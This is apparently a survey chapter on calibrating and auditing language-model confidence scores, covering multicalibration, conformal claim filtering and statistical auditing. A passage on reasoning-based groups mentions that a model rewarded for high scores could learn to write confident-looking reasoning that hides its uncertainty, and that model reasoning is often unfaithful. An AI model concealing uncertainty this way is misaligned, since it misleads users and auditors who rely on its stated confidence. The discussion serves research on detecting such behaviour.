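Most of the improvement came from correcting the scores, whether or not the correction used groups. On every dataset, histogram binning achieved more than 93% of the modified algorithm's improvement. The original patching algorithm did worse than histogram binning on all six datasets. Detommaso and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other starting scores, and across all three scores the original algorithm did worse than histogram binning in 17 of 18 cases.

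The four methods probably tied on MathQA because the scores contained almost no information about which answers were correct. When the researchers treated every score above one half as a prediction that the answer was correct, each of the tied methods was right 77.8% of the time. Giving every answer the same score, equal to the average accuracy, would produce the same percentage and a Brier score of 0.778 × 0.222 ≈ 0.173.

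Larger bins alone reduced the original algorithm's Brier score on MMLU from 0.252 to 0.227, close to the full modified version's 0.225. The two-number correction without larger bins made results worse on five of the six datasets. The scores in an ordinary bin are almost identical, so a slope fitted to them mostly reflects noise.

A Brier score for the whole test set can hide improvements within groups, so Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration within 16 MMLU topics, using categories assigned by a model as the groups. The squared calibration error, averaged over the topics, was 0.091 before correction, 0.032 with histogram binning, 0.027 with linear scaling and 0.023 with the modified algorithm. The modified algorithm did better than linear scaling on all 16 topics, though often by very little. Its advantage over histogram binning was largest in ethics, where its error was 0.019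 and histogram binning's was 0.070, but the latter varied widely among the four models. In religion, histogram binning did better.

### Groups based on reasoning

Groups made a larger difference in Fedorova and colleagues' experiments. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, reason through and answer questions from MMLU (83% accuracy), the harder MMLU-Pro (75%), and two short-answer datasets, TriviaQA (62%) and PopQA (21%). The same model then judged each answer without seeing the reasoning, and its P(True) was the starting score. The researchers ran the patching algorithm with topic groups, with reasoning groups, and with both. The table gives Brier scores on held-out test questions.

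| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone on every dataset except PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. The subject of a question is apparently more informative there about whether the model will answer correctly. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups also helped least on PopQA, where the gain was about as large as the standard error of each score.

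P(True), the starting score, barely separated right answers from wrong ones on the multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on MMLU was 83.3%, so giving every answer a score of 0.833 would result in a Brier score of 0.139, and histogram binning reached 0.137. The same calculation for MMLU-Pro gives 0.186, against 0.184 for histogram binning. Nearly all the useful information in the final scores for these two datasets therefore came from the groups. A better starting score might leave less for the groups to add.

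Showing the reasoning to the model that judges the answer would be one way to get a better starting score. Fedorova and colleagues prefer groups because groups work with any starting score and the algorithm enforces calibration on topics at the same time. Their experiments compare different groups and correction methods, though, so they don't show whether a judge that reads the reasoning would do as well.

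They illustrate the benefit with questions about computer security. After correction by topic, some of the MMLU answers in this group had scores between 0.70 and 0.80. The average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so these answers looked well calibrated. Dividing them by whether the reasoning had seriously considered more than one answer gave a different picture:

| Reasoning | Answers | Average score | Accuracy |
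|---|---|---|---|
| Considered several answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The figure of 34 is calculated from the percentages and the 53 other answers. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Even so, a 95% confidence interval for the 50.0% is about 33% to 67%, well below the average score.

This works even if the written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Models' reasoning is often unfaithful. For example, a hint in the prompt can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. But the correction relies only on how often answers are correct when the reasoning has a certain feature. If answers that follow visible hesitation are right half the time, 0.50 is a calibrated score for them, whether or not the hesitation affected the answer.

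The relationship between the feature and accuracy must stay the same after calibration. It could change if a developer rewarded the model for high scores, because the model could learn to write reasoning that looks confident. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this by never using the scores in training. They add that even a model that hid its uncertainty might do so in a recognisable way, such as by sounding unusually confident, which a new question could then detect.

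The result doesn't depend much on which model labels the reasoning. With both kinds of group, the MMLU Brier score was 0.121 when Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning and 0.124 when the smaller Qwen3-4B did, both better than the 0.127 for topics alone. The researchers also tried four features that require no model: the length of the reasoning and the frequency of three kinds of phrase, such as "perhaps" and "however". Adding these to the topic groups gave 0.118 on MMLU and lowered the Brier score on all four datasets, though only slightly on PopQA. Detommaso and colleagues' modified algorithm produced similar gains.

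Adding reasoning groups to topic groups had no consistent effect on calibration within topics. On MMLU, the average squared calibration error per topic was 0.008 with topic groups and 0.010 with both kinds of group. This difference is too small to interpret, because an average MMLU topic had about 160 test answers, and with ten score bins, chance can give even a perfectly calibrated score an error of about 0.01. The worst topic in each dataset is more informative. On PopQA, its error was 0.436 with histogram binning, 0.192 with reasoning groups alone, 0.090 with topic groups alone and 0.096 with both. Reasoning groups removed much of the error in a topic the algorithm had no information about, but topic groups removed more, so a company that needs accurate scores for a particular topic should still include it as a group.

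The method helped less with predicting whether people would label a chatbot's response unsafe. Topic groups alone gave a Brier score of 0.107, and adding the ten reasoning questions reduced it only to 0.106. Five more questions about safety lowered it to 0.102 but raised the error in the worst topic from 0.062 to 0.106. The reasoning questions therefore have to suit the task.

### When a simple correction is enough

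Multicalibration may be unnecessary for a model that is already well calibrated. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times across nine datasets. They chose 10 to 20 groups for each dataset, mostly by attributes such as race, sex and age, and measured the calibration error in the group where it was highest.

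Most of their evidence comes from tabular data, such as records of income, loans and medical spending. Simple neural networks, random forests and logistic regression were usually well calibrated after ordinary training, both overall and within groups. On four of the five tabular datasets, multicalibration improved calibration in the worst group by 0.01 or less, if at all. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications, the improvement was 0.03 to 0.07, and the models there had been less well calibrated to begin with.

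Multicalibration helped more often with text and images, where it improved results for the worst group in five of six cases. The table shows the worst group's smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) in two of the text experiments. The researchers further trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise toxic comments, and trained ResNet-56, a neural network, to classify product reviews. Isotonic regression fits a single rising curve from old scores to new ones for all groups.

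| Correction | DistilBERT, comments | ResNet-56, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| Original patching | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Game-based multicalibration | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.032 | 0.078 |

Isotonic regression, which uses no information about the groups, did best for DistilBERT. For ResNet-56, the original patching algorithm was clearly better, but it reduced the model's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%, partly because multicalibration needs data that could otherwise have been used for training.

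These findings carry over only in part to large language models that answer questions. Hansen and colleagues trained each model on labels for the outcome it had to predict, such as whether a comment was toxic. As Błasiok and colleagues' theorem suggests, this kind of training tends to produce multicalibration. By contrast, nobody trained Qwen3-8B's P(True) on whether its answers were correct. Its uncorrected Brier score on MMLU is 0.233, much worse than the 0.139 a constant score would get, so P(True) doesn't count as calibrated from the start.

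The studies also chose groups differently. Hansen and colleagues chose groups that deserve protection, such as comments that mention Muslims or Black people, whether or not the model made more mistakes on them. Fedorova and colleagues looked for groups likely to reveal mistakes. A simple correction can be enough for the protected groups and still miss a lot of error that would show up in reasoning groups.

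Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, because it is fast and has no settings to choose, and then checking the worst group. This advice applies to language models too. Multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and many settings brought no improvement. Trying all of them took one to two hours with 100,000 calibration examples, even for simple models. The researchers also left out groups with less than 0.5% of the data, to avoid overfitting. With 5,000 labelled answers, a group at that cutoff has only 25 members.

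### Computer code

Code is a convenient setting for studying multicalibration because automatic tests can label each program as correct or incorrect. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, had three models write ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests. Their starting score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole output, including any reasoning. They grouped the programs by complexity, length and programming language.

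The reported skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the Brier score of a constant prediction, which gives every program the average accuracy as its score. Perfect predictions get a skill score of 1, and a negative value means the constant prediction would have been better.

| Benchmark and model | None | Histogram binning | Multiaccuracy | Original patching | Modified patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
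| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E, Qwen3-Coder | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E, GPT-OSS | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −1.86 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −1.63 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.75 | 0.15 |
| McEval, Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| McEval, GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
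| McEval, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −0.67 | 0.11 | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.48 |

Groups helped much more here than in Detommaso and colleagues' experiments. The average skill score was 0.35 with modified patching and 0.16 with histogram binning. The original patching algorithm again overfitted, and did worse than histogram binning in seven of the eight cases. A linear regression designed only for multiaccuracy did about as well as modified patching, and better on MultiPL-E.

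The highest skill score, 0.76, probably overstates how well the method can judge code. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS mostly failed by producing no usable program, and about 91% of the programs it did produce were correct. The length groups are based on the program's length, so they may only have identified the missing programs, which a user would notice without a score.

On McEval, which covers 40 programming languages, grouping by language helped more than any other single kind of group, and using all three kinds together worked best. For example, Qwen3-Coder's squared calibration error on Rust programs was 0.556, a typical gap of about 75 percentage points between score and accuracy. Platt scaling, a standard correction that ignores groups, reduced the gap to about 50 points, while modified patching reduced it to about 19. Using groups would therefore help a Rust programmer far more than the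 overall skill score suggests, but the corrected scores would still be too inaccurate to take literally.

### Long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and each can have its own score. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) split biographies written by language models into short factual claims and formed overlapping groups from attributes of the person, such as sex. Standard calibration worked well over all the claims but failed within some groups. Multicalibration improved the scores within groups and kept them calibrated overall.

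Accurate scores for single claims don't show whether the whole answer is right. If a biography has 20 claims with a score of 0.95 each and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. In practice, errors are rarely independent. For instance, if the model confuses two people with the same name, most of the claims may be wrong together.

Conformal prediction avoids this problem by treating the whole answer as the unit. Mohri and Hashimoto's version from 2024, which Liu and Wu build on, deletes doubtful claims until the remaining ones are all correct with a chosen probability. With an allowed error rate α, it works as follows:

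1. Split each answer in the calibration data into claims, and give every claim a score and a correctness label.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. This is the highest score of any false claim.
3. Put the cut-offs of all n answers in order, from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim whose score is at or below that cut-off.

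Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and only the claim scored 0.60 is false. The answer's cut-off is 0.60, which also removes the true claim scored 0.40. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, step 3 selects the 90th cut-off.

To prove this, suppose a new answer, whose cut-off is unknown, comes from the same distribution as the other 99. Its cut-off is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the selected one. In that case, step 4 removes every false claim.

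This guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, because the method uses only their order. But poor scores make the answers less useful. If the scores were random, the method would have to delete most of the true claims to remove the false ones, and an answer with no claims left counts as a success.

The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) notes about its own version of the filter. Liu and Wu suggest that biographies of local politicians may contain more errors than those of national leaders. If the two kinds were equally common, the filter could meet a 90% target by leaving 98% of the leaders' biographies free of errors but only 82% of the local politicians'.

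Liu and Wu extend the method to groups much as patching extends calibration. The algorithm starts with one cut-off for all answers and finds the group whose success rate is furthest from the target, taking group size into account. It recalculates the cut-off from that group's answers alone, applies the new cut-off to that group, and repeats until the worst error stops falling. In their experiments, the ordinary filter missed its target within some groups, and the group methods came closer. The condition they aim for resembles multiaccuracy more than multicalibration, because it requires the right success rate in each group as a whole but not separately at each cut-off.

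Small groups limit this approach. With α = 0.1, step 3 needs at least nine answers from a group, because with eight it would require the ninth cut-off when there are only eight. With α = 0.01, it needs at least 99. Someone has to check every claim in each answer.

Stricter guarantees for groups can also mean deleting more claims. Liu and Wu describe concurrent work by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) that sets a target for the share of claims to keep and can take groups into account, although its experiments used only five non-overlapping groups. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines scores from several language models and keeps substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods with a guarantee for each group. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) varies the cut-off with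 prompt features, because a single cut-off is too lenient on hard prompts and too strict on easy ones. In its experiments, success rates were close to the target at every level of difficulty.

Deleting claims doesn't work well for an answer that contains only one. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme instead make a doubtful claim less specific. For example, a model asked for the largest US city might answer "Los Angeles" in most samples, and "Chicago" or "New York" in others. The method groups the sampled answers by meaning, then builds larger and larger sets by starting with the most common answer and adding similar ones. A language model then writes a vaguer statement to cover each set, such as "The largest city in the United States is a coastal city", which is true. Calibration data determine how vague the statements must be to keep the error rate below a chosen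 limit. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a set of difficult questions, but its answers were less specific.

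## Checking a model that someone else trained

A regulator or customer usually receives a finished predictor and has no say in how the developer trained it. They can run it on their own questions, read the scores, and work out which groups each claim belongs to without seeing inside the model. But they have to pay for labels that show whether each claim is correct.

An auditor might look for one group on which the model is miscalibrated, such as dosage questions where answers with a score of 0.90 are right only 70% of the time. A more ambitious auditor might estimate the multicalibration error, which is the calibration error of the worst group in the class. To certify the model, an auditor must show that no group in the class has an error above the tolerance.

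One badly miscalibrated group is enough to prove that a predictor isn't multicalibrated, and anyone can confirm the finding with fresh labels. A search that finds no such group is much weaker evidence that the predictor is multicalibrated, because the search may have missed a group or had too few labels to distinguish its error from noise. A certificate of multicalibration has to rule out both possibilities. An estimate of the largest error in any group, with a known margin, would do this. If the estimate is 0.02 and the margin is 0.01, no group's error exceeds 0.03.

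### The cost of seeing one bad group

Suppose a group makes up 1% of all claims, and 10% of those claims have a score of about 0.70 but are correct only 60% of the time. If an auditor labels 100 of these low-accuracy claims, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 10-point gap is about two standard errors. But only one claim in 1,000 is of this kind, so an auditor who samples at random has to label about 100,000 claims to get 100 of them.

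Even this is optimistic, because with 100 useful labels, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the gap only about 58% of the time. An auditor also usually checks more than one combination of group and score. With 100 groups and ten score bins, there are 1,000 combinations, and about 50 would fail by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among all 1,000 tests, which makes each test much stricter.

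| Aim | Labels in the bin | Labels under random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 58% chance of detecting the gap | 100 | 100,000 |
| 80% chance | 170 | 170,000 |
| 80% chance, corrected for 1,000 combinations | 520 | 520,000 |

Targeted sampling avoids nearly all of this labelling, because the auditor can find a claim's score and group without a label. The auditor can run the predictor on 100,000 unlabelled claims, pick out the 100 in the bin, and label only those. At five minutes per label, that takes about 8 hours instead of 8,300. But the auditor has to suspect the group beforehand. Getting 100 labelled claims for each of the 1,000 combinations could again take up to 100,000 labels, although each label counts towards every group the claim belongs to.

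A 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy in a small bin can add only 0.0001 to the multicalibration error, so finding it requires looking at the bin directly as well as estimating the error.

Giving small groups full weight creates the opposite problem. Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives every claim a score of 0.70, and the auditor has 25 labels for each of 100 separate groups. The worst group will typically appear off by about 25 points. In the experiments in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), the unadjusted maximum over groups was seldom more than a few times what chance would produce. The paper therefore divides each group's error by the amount expected from noise before taking the maximum. This division also shrinks real errors in small groups.

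*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) reduces the need for data by testing only whether any poorly calibrated group exists. A hospital could use the result to decide whether to collect more data, but would not learn which patients have unreliable scores.

### Searching when there are too many groups to list

An auditor can check 50 groups one by one, but with 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about a million ways to choose which attributes define a group, too many to check individually. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied this problem for yes-or-no classifiers in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They wanted the rate of positive decisions, or of false positives, to be about the same in every group as in the whole population.

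As in learning, the main obstacle is computation rather than the amount of data. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group for which the requirement fails is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the same problem that the patching algorithm solves in each round. This problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple classes such as groups defined by a combination of attributes.

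However, the equivalence holds separately for each data set, so an auditor can use a learning program that works well on some data to search that data for violations. Kearns and colleagues did this with fast regression methods on a data set about communities and crime. Their groups included all those that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define.

### Predicting the model's losses

Gollakota and colleagues' work on loss prediction gives a similar test for multicalibration. Anyone who can predict the Brier penalties better than the score's own estimate, v(1 − v), has found a failure. An auditor can use this as follows:

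1. Label a sample of claims and compute each claim's penalty, (y − v)².
2. On half of the sample, fit a regression that predicts the penalty from the question, the answer and the score.
3. On the other half, compare the regression's squared error with the squared error of v(1 − v).
4. If the regression does better by more than chance would explain, weight each claim by (predicted penalty − v(1 − v)) × (1 − 2v). These weights show where the scores are too low (positive weights) or too high (negative weights).

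In the example of state capitals and academic citations, a regression that can tell the subjects apart would predict penalties of 0.13 and 0.29 instead of 0.21, which would lower the mean squared error by 0.08² = 0.0064. The weights in step 4 would be +0.032 for capitals and −0.032 for citations. Rescaling them to +1 and −1 gives a test function with an error of 0.20, the full gap between score and accuracy. The auditor would find this gap without having to think of splitting the questions by subject.

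Gollakota and colleagues prove that if the regression improves on the score's own estimate by α, the weights in step 4 reveal a violation of at least α/2. They also prove that if weights of this form show a violation of size β, an improvement of at least β² is possible. To certify that the violation is at most 0.05 for such weights, an auditor would have to show that no regression in a suitable family can improve on the score's estimate by more than 0.0025. Testing one regression and finding no improvement isn't enough, because a better regression may exist.

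They tested the idea on two data sets, one about credit defaults with 13 groups and one about bank marketing with 15. They trained six kinds of predictor and tried to predict the losses of each with four kinds of regression. With all four, the improvement in loss prediction grew with the calibration error in the predictor's worst group. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated, the improvement was also larger in the groups with larger errors. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible even within groups. The test therefore distinguished good predictors from bad ones, but they tried it only on tables of records, not on text.

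Gollakota and colleagues suggest covering the test's blind spot at a score of 0.50 by using several penalties with different blind spots. An auditor could also avoid blind spots by predicting the residual y − v directly, as learning algorithms do.

A customer may also have information that the developer didn't. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a model for screening X-rays and has its doctors' notes as well. The model's scores may be multicalibrated for complicated rules about the image but not for a simple rule about the notes, and a developer's certificate would not cover that rule.

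Fixing every violation an audit finds doesn't make a predictor multicalibrated for everything the audit could search. Ye and Li point out that after finitely many corrections, the test functions still have small correlations with the residuals. If each of 100 test functions has a correlation of 0.01, their sum can have a correlation of 1. The guarantee therefore covers only combinations of limited size.

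### Grading can be harder than building

Kearns and colleagues measure one error for each group, such as the difference between the group's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate. Multicalibration measures a group's error separately at each score value and adds up the sizes of these errors. In October 2026, Okoroafor proved that this can make the total very hard to compute, even for classes where learning is easy.

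A small version of the construction has three equally common topics and the scores 1/3, 2/3 and 1:

| Topic | Accuracy | Score that is too low | Score that is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Half of the claims about topic C have the correct score of 2/3. Every other claim has one of the wrong scores in the table, and each topic has equal numbers of scores that are too low and too high. Each wrong score adds 1/36 to the error if it is too high and subtracts 1/36 if it is too low. The class contains every test function that is +1 or −1 on each topic.

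With +1 on all three topics, the errors at 1/3 have the same sign and add up to 2/36, and so do those at 1. But the errors at 2/3 cancel, because this score is too high for A and too low for B. Changing B to −1 stops the errors at 2/3 from cancelling but makes those at 1 cancel. Under every choice of signs, the errors cancel at one or more of the three scores, so the multicalibration error is 4/36, or about 0.11.

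With many topics and scores, finding the choice that loses least is equivalent to the MAX-CUT problem. Each score is a point, and each topic is a line between its two wrong scores. The task is to divide the points into two sets so that as many lines as possible run from one set to the other. This is NP-hard, and so is getting within a certain constant factor of the best answer. Okoroafor concludes that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can estimate the multicalibration error within a small constant factor for every predictor and class.

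Learning is trivial for the same class, because a program can find the test function with the largest weighted total by picking the better sign for each topic separately. A developer could also avoid all error in the example by giving each topic a score equal to its accuracy. The developer can choose a predictor whose error is easy to control, but the auditor has to grade whatever predictor they are given.

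Swap multicalibration removes the difficulty by allowing a different test function at each score. Nothing has to cancel, so the swap error in the example is 6/36, or about 0.17. In general, two searches per score value are enough, one for the largest positive bias and one for the largest negative bias.

The table gives the requirements for estimating to within 0.05, for a predictor with 20 score values and a class with a VC dimension of 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms. A search is one call to a program that finds the best test function for a given set of weights.

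| Estimate | Labelled claims | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Swap error | 800,000 | 40 |
| Ordinary error | 48,000 | about 1 million |
| Ordinary error, up to a factor of 4.5 | 40,000 | fewer than 80 |

The second row requires a million searches because the auditor tries every combination of signs for the 20 scores. Ten scores would require only 1,024, which may be feasible. If the auditor can list the groups, they can compute both errors with simple averages. The hardness result therefore matters when the class of groups is rich and the scores are finely graded.

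The last row could support a loose certificate. From an estimate of 0.01 with a margin of 0.01, we could conclude only that the ordinary error is at most about 0.09.

When nobody can efficiently measure the multicalibration error over a class of groups, an auditor may do better to ask how the developer obtained the scores. Some learning algorithms can provably keep that error low even so. But the auditor would then have to verify that the developer ran the algorithm correctly, on data that represent the claims in question. A customer with enough labels could instead correct the scores without auditing them first.

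### Whether a standard should use the swap version

The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a predictor that passes a swap test also passes the ordinary one. But the swap error can be much larger. In one of Okoroafor's examples, half of the claims at each score have an accuracy 25 points above the score, and the other half 25 points below. Each test function in the class detects this error at only one score. With 20 scores, the ordinary error is 0.0125 and the swap error is 0.25. The swap error describes this predictor better, because every score is 25 points off for both halves of its claims.

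The main objection is that the known method for estimating the swap error needs far more labels than the known method for the ordinary error. For m score values and VC dimension d, the best proven lower bound on the number of labels needed for the swap error grows as √(md), while the known method for the ordinary error uses a number that grows as m + d. Since √(md) is never more than half of m + d, these results leave open whether estimating the swap error has to take more labels.

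A swap test might also reject predictors that are good enough by the ordinary standard. Rounding their scores can fix this. Okoroafor proves that if the ordinary error is ε, rounding to the midpoints of K equal intervals gives a swap error of at most Kε + 1/(2K). For ε = 0.001 and K = 22, the bound is about 0.045, and no score moves by more than 0.023. The older bound from Gopalan, Kim and Reingold is 0.3 in this case.

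These results favour using the swap version on a fixed grid of perhaps 10 or 20 scores whenever a standard covers more groups than an auditor can list. An auditor with a short list of groups can easily report both errors.

### Errors that no amount of data can measure

A standard could instead measure how far the scores would have to move to become perfectly multicalibrated. However, *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some cases no finite number of labels is enough to estimate this distance.

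Their counterexample needs only three equally common kinds of claim and two overlapping groups, which could be mathematics and Spanish:

| Kind of claim | Groups | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in English | Mathematics | 80% | 0.50 |
| Mathematics in Spanish | Both | 20% | 0.50 |
| History in Spanish | Spanish | 80% | 0.50 |

Both groups have an accuracy of 50%, so the scores are perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is zero. Suppose the accuracy in Spanish history is 80.01% rather than 80%. The accuracy in Spanish is then 50.005%, so a score of 0.50 is no longer exactly right. Changing the score of every Spanish claim to 0.50005 would correct this but make the scores for mathematics wrong. The only scores that are exactly right for both groups are the true accuracies, which are 30 points away from 0.50 for every kind of claim. The distance therefore jumps from 0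 to 0.30. However many labels an auditor has, a difference in accuracy too small for the auditor to detect could cause the same jump.

The worst group's calibration error doesn't jump in this way, and it barely changes in this example. But it doesn't measure how much the scores must change to repair the model's calibration. Derhake and colleagues construct a case in which even halving a small worst-group error requires a large change to the scores. This limitation matters more to a developer planning a repair than to a user, whom an error of 0.005 points harms very little.

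Requiring calibration on every intersection of groups also removes the jump. In the example, "mathematics in Spanish" becomes a group of its own, and the distance is about 0.30 whether the accuracy in Spanish history is 80% or 80.01%. This version is practical to audit if there are few groups and no combination is too rare. But k groups can divide the claims into almost 2ᵏ cells. In Derhake and colleagues' hardest case, every score is 0.50, and the auditor has to tell whether every cell has an accuracy of 50%, or the claims are always right in half of the cells and always wrong in the rest. The auditor can't distinguish these two cases until two labelled claims come from the same cell, which takes roughly a million labels with 40 groups.

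### Checking after every label

Auditors often look at each result before choosing what to test next. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. Someone who recomputes a p-value after every label and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually reject even a perfect model.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the p-value with a running bet. They designed the method to test whether accuracy falls below a threshold in any sufficiently large group. It also works for calibration if the threshold is the score itself:

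1. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a group to bet against, such as chemistry questions with a score of 0.70.
2. The auditor draws a claim at random from that group and labels it.
3. To bet that the accuracy is only 60%, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.60/0.70 ≈ 0.86 if the claim is correct and by 0.40/0.30 ≈ 1.33 if it is not.
4. The auditor may then stop, continue or switch to another group, and keeps the stake when switching.
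5. If the stake ever reaches 20, the auditor reports a failure.

If the score is right, the average stake after one bet is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 1.33 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The same holds in every other group if the score is multicalibrated. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and has no expected gain has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the groups and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of groups.

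If the true accuracy is 60%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 130 labels. If it is 40%, and the bet is adjusted to match, this takes about 16 labels. These figures assume that the auditor bets on the right group from the start. Betting on well-calibrated groups tends to shrink the stake, so the most powerful version that Zhou and colleagues tested divides the stake among bets that start at different times. It also adjusts the odds as labels come in.

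The auditor uses a second bet to decide when a model has passed. This bet is against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within a fixed budget of labels. A valid test provably cannot reject this hypothesis usefully before the budget runs out, because the strategy might still succeed. The auditor therefore waits until then to start betting that the chosen groups meet the threshold.

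Passing an audit therefore shows only that one search strategy found no failing group. It would guarantee that no such group exists only if the strategy were certain to find any failing group eventually and had an unlimited budget. Random sampling combined with a sufficiently flexible model of the errors can meet the first condition, but nobody can tell from a finite audit how close it has come to that guarantee.

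Zhou and colleagues' simulations show that a pass can be misleading. They used graduate-level science questions and simulated models that were weak in chemistry, especially on the harder questions. Auditing strategies fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly from known groups, often passed these models. Strategies that adapted to earlier labels found the weakness much more often. An auditor who knew the weak group from the start needed only about 15 to 25 labels when the weakness was large enough.

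They also audited a language model system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor received only a numerical representation of each query, not its category. It still sampled the less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. Both experiments tested accuracy in groups that made up at least 5% of the cases, so they don't show how many labels an adaptive audit would need to find a calibration error in a group that makes up 1%.

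## When the questions change or an adversary chooses them

An audit tests a score on one mix of questions, but the mix can change afterwards. Students may ask more about mathematics before exams, and a service that opens in a new country receives questions in another language. Multicalibration protects against some of these changes even if nobody foresaw them. It protects less well against people who choose questions, sources or models to make the scores wrong.

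### Reweighting the old questions

Let w(x) be the frequency of claim x in the new mix divided by its frequency in the old one. An average over the new mix is then a weighted average over the old one:

E_new[y − f(x)] = E_old[w(x)·(y − f(x))].

The left-hand side is the accuracy in the new mix minus the average score there. The right-hand side is the average error of a group in the old mix, with w in place of the group's rule g. If that weighted error is zero in the old mix, the average score in the new mix equals the accuracy there.

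In the earlier example, the model had 90% accuracy on state capitals and 50% on academic citations. Moving from equal numbers of each to three citations for every capital lowered the overall accuracy to 60%, so a score of 0.70 was 0.10 too high. The ratio w is 0.5 for capitals and 1.5 for citations, and the weighted error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.20 = −0.10, which matches that gap. Scores of 0.90 for capitals and 0.50 for citations, which are calibrated within each subject, now average 0.60. Their average would match the accuracy for any mix of the two subjects, without any labels from the new mix.

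The ratio can also be a weighted sum of group rules. Here it is 0.5 times the rule for capitals plus 1.5 times the rule for citations. If the multicalibration error in the old mix is α, the calibration error in the new mix is at most α times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Large changes in the mix of questions make the guarantee much weaker. If questions in Bangla rise from 1% of the total to 50%, the ratio is 50 for Bangla and about 0.5 for everything else, and the weights add up to 50. A multicalibration error of 0.01 in the old mix then guarantees only that the error in the new mix is at most 0.50. To guarantee at most 0.05, the old error would have to be 0.001.

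*HappyMap* (2023) points out that estimating the average accuracy requires only multiaccuracy. Multicalibration also keeps the scores calibrated in the new mix, because the same equation holds among claims that share a score. Keeping the scores calibrated within a group is harder. For scores on chemistry questions to stay calibrated when Bangla becomes more common, the class must also include the group "chemistry questions in Bangla". Ye and Li prove a general version of this.

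The guarantee can fail if the ratio isn't a combination of groups in the class. In the earlier example with mathematics, history, English and Spanish, every claim had a score of 0.70, and the accuracy was 70% in all four groups but only 50% for mathematics in Spanish. If Spanish rises from half of the questions to 80%, the accuracy is still 70%, and the same is true if mathematics rises to 80%. But if both rise independently, 64% of the questions are about mathematics in Spanish, and the accuracy falls to about 63%. The ratio for either change alone is a combination of the four groups, but the ratio for both changes together isn't.

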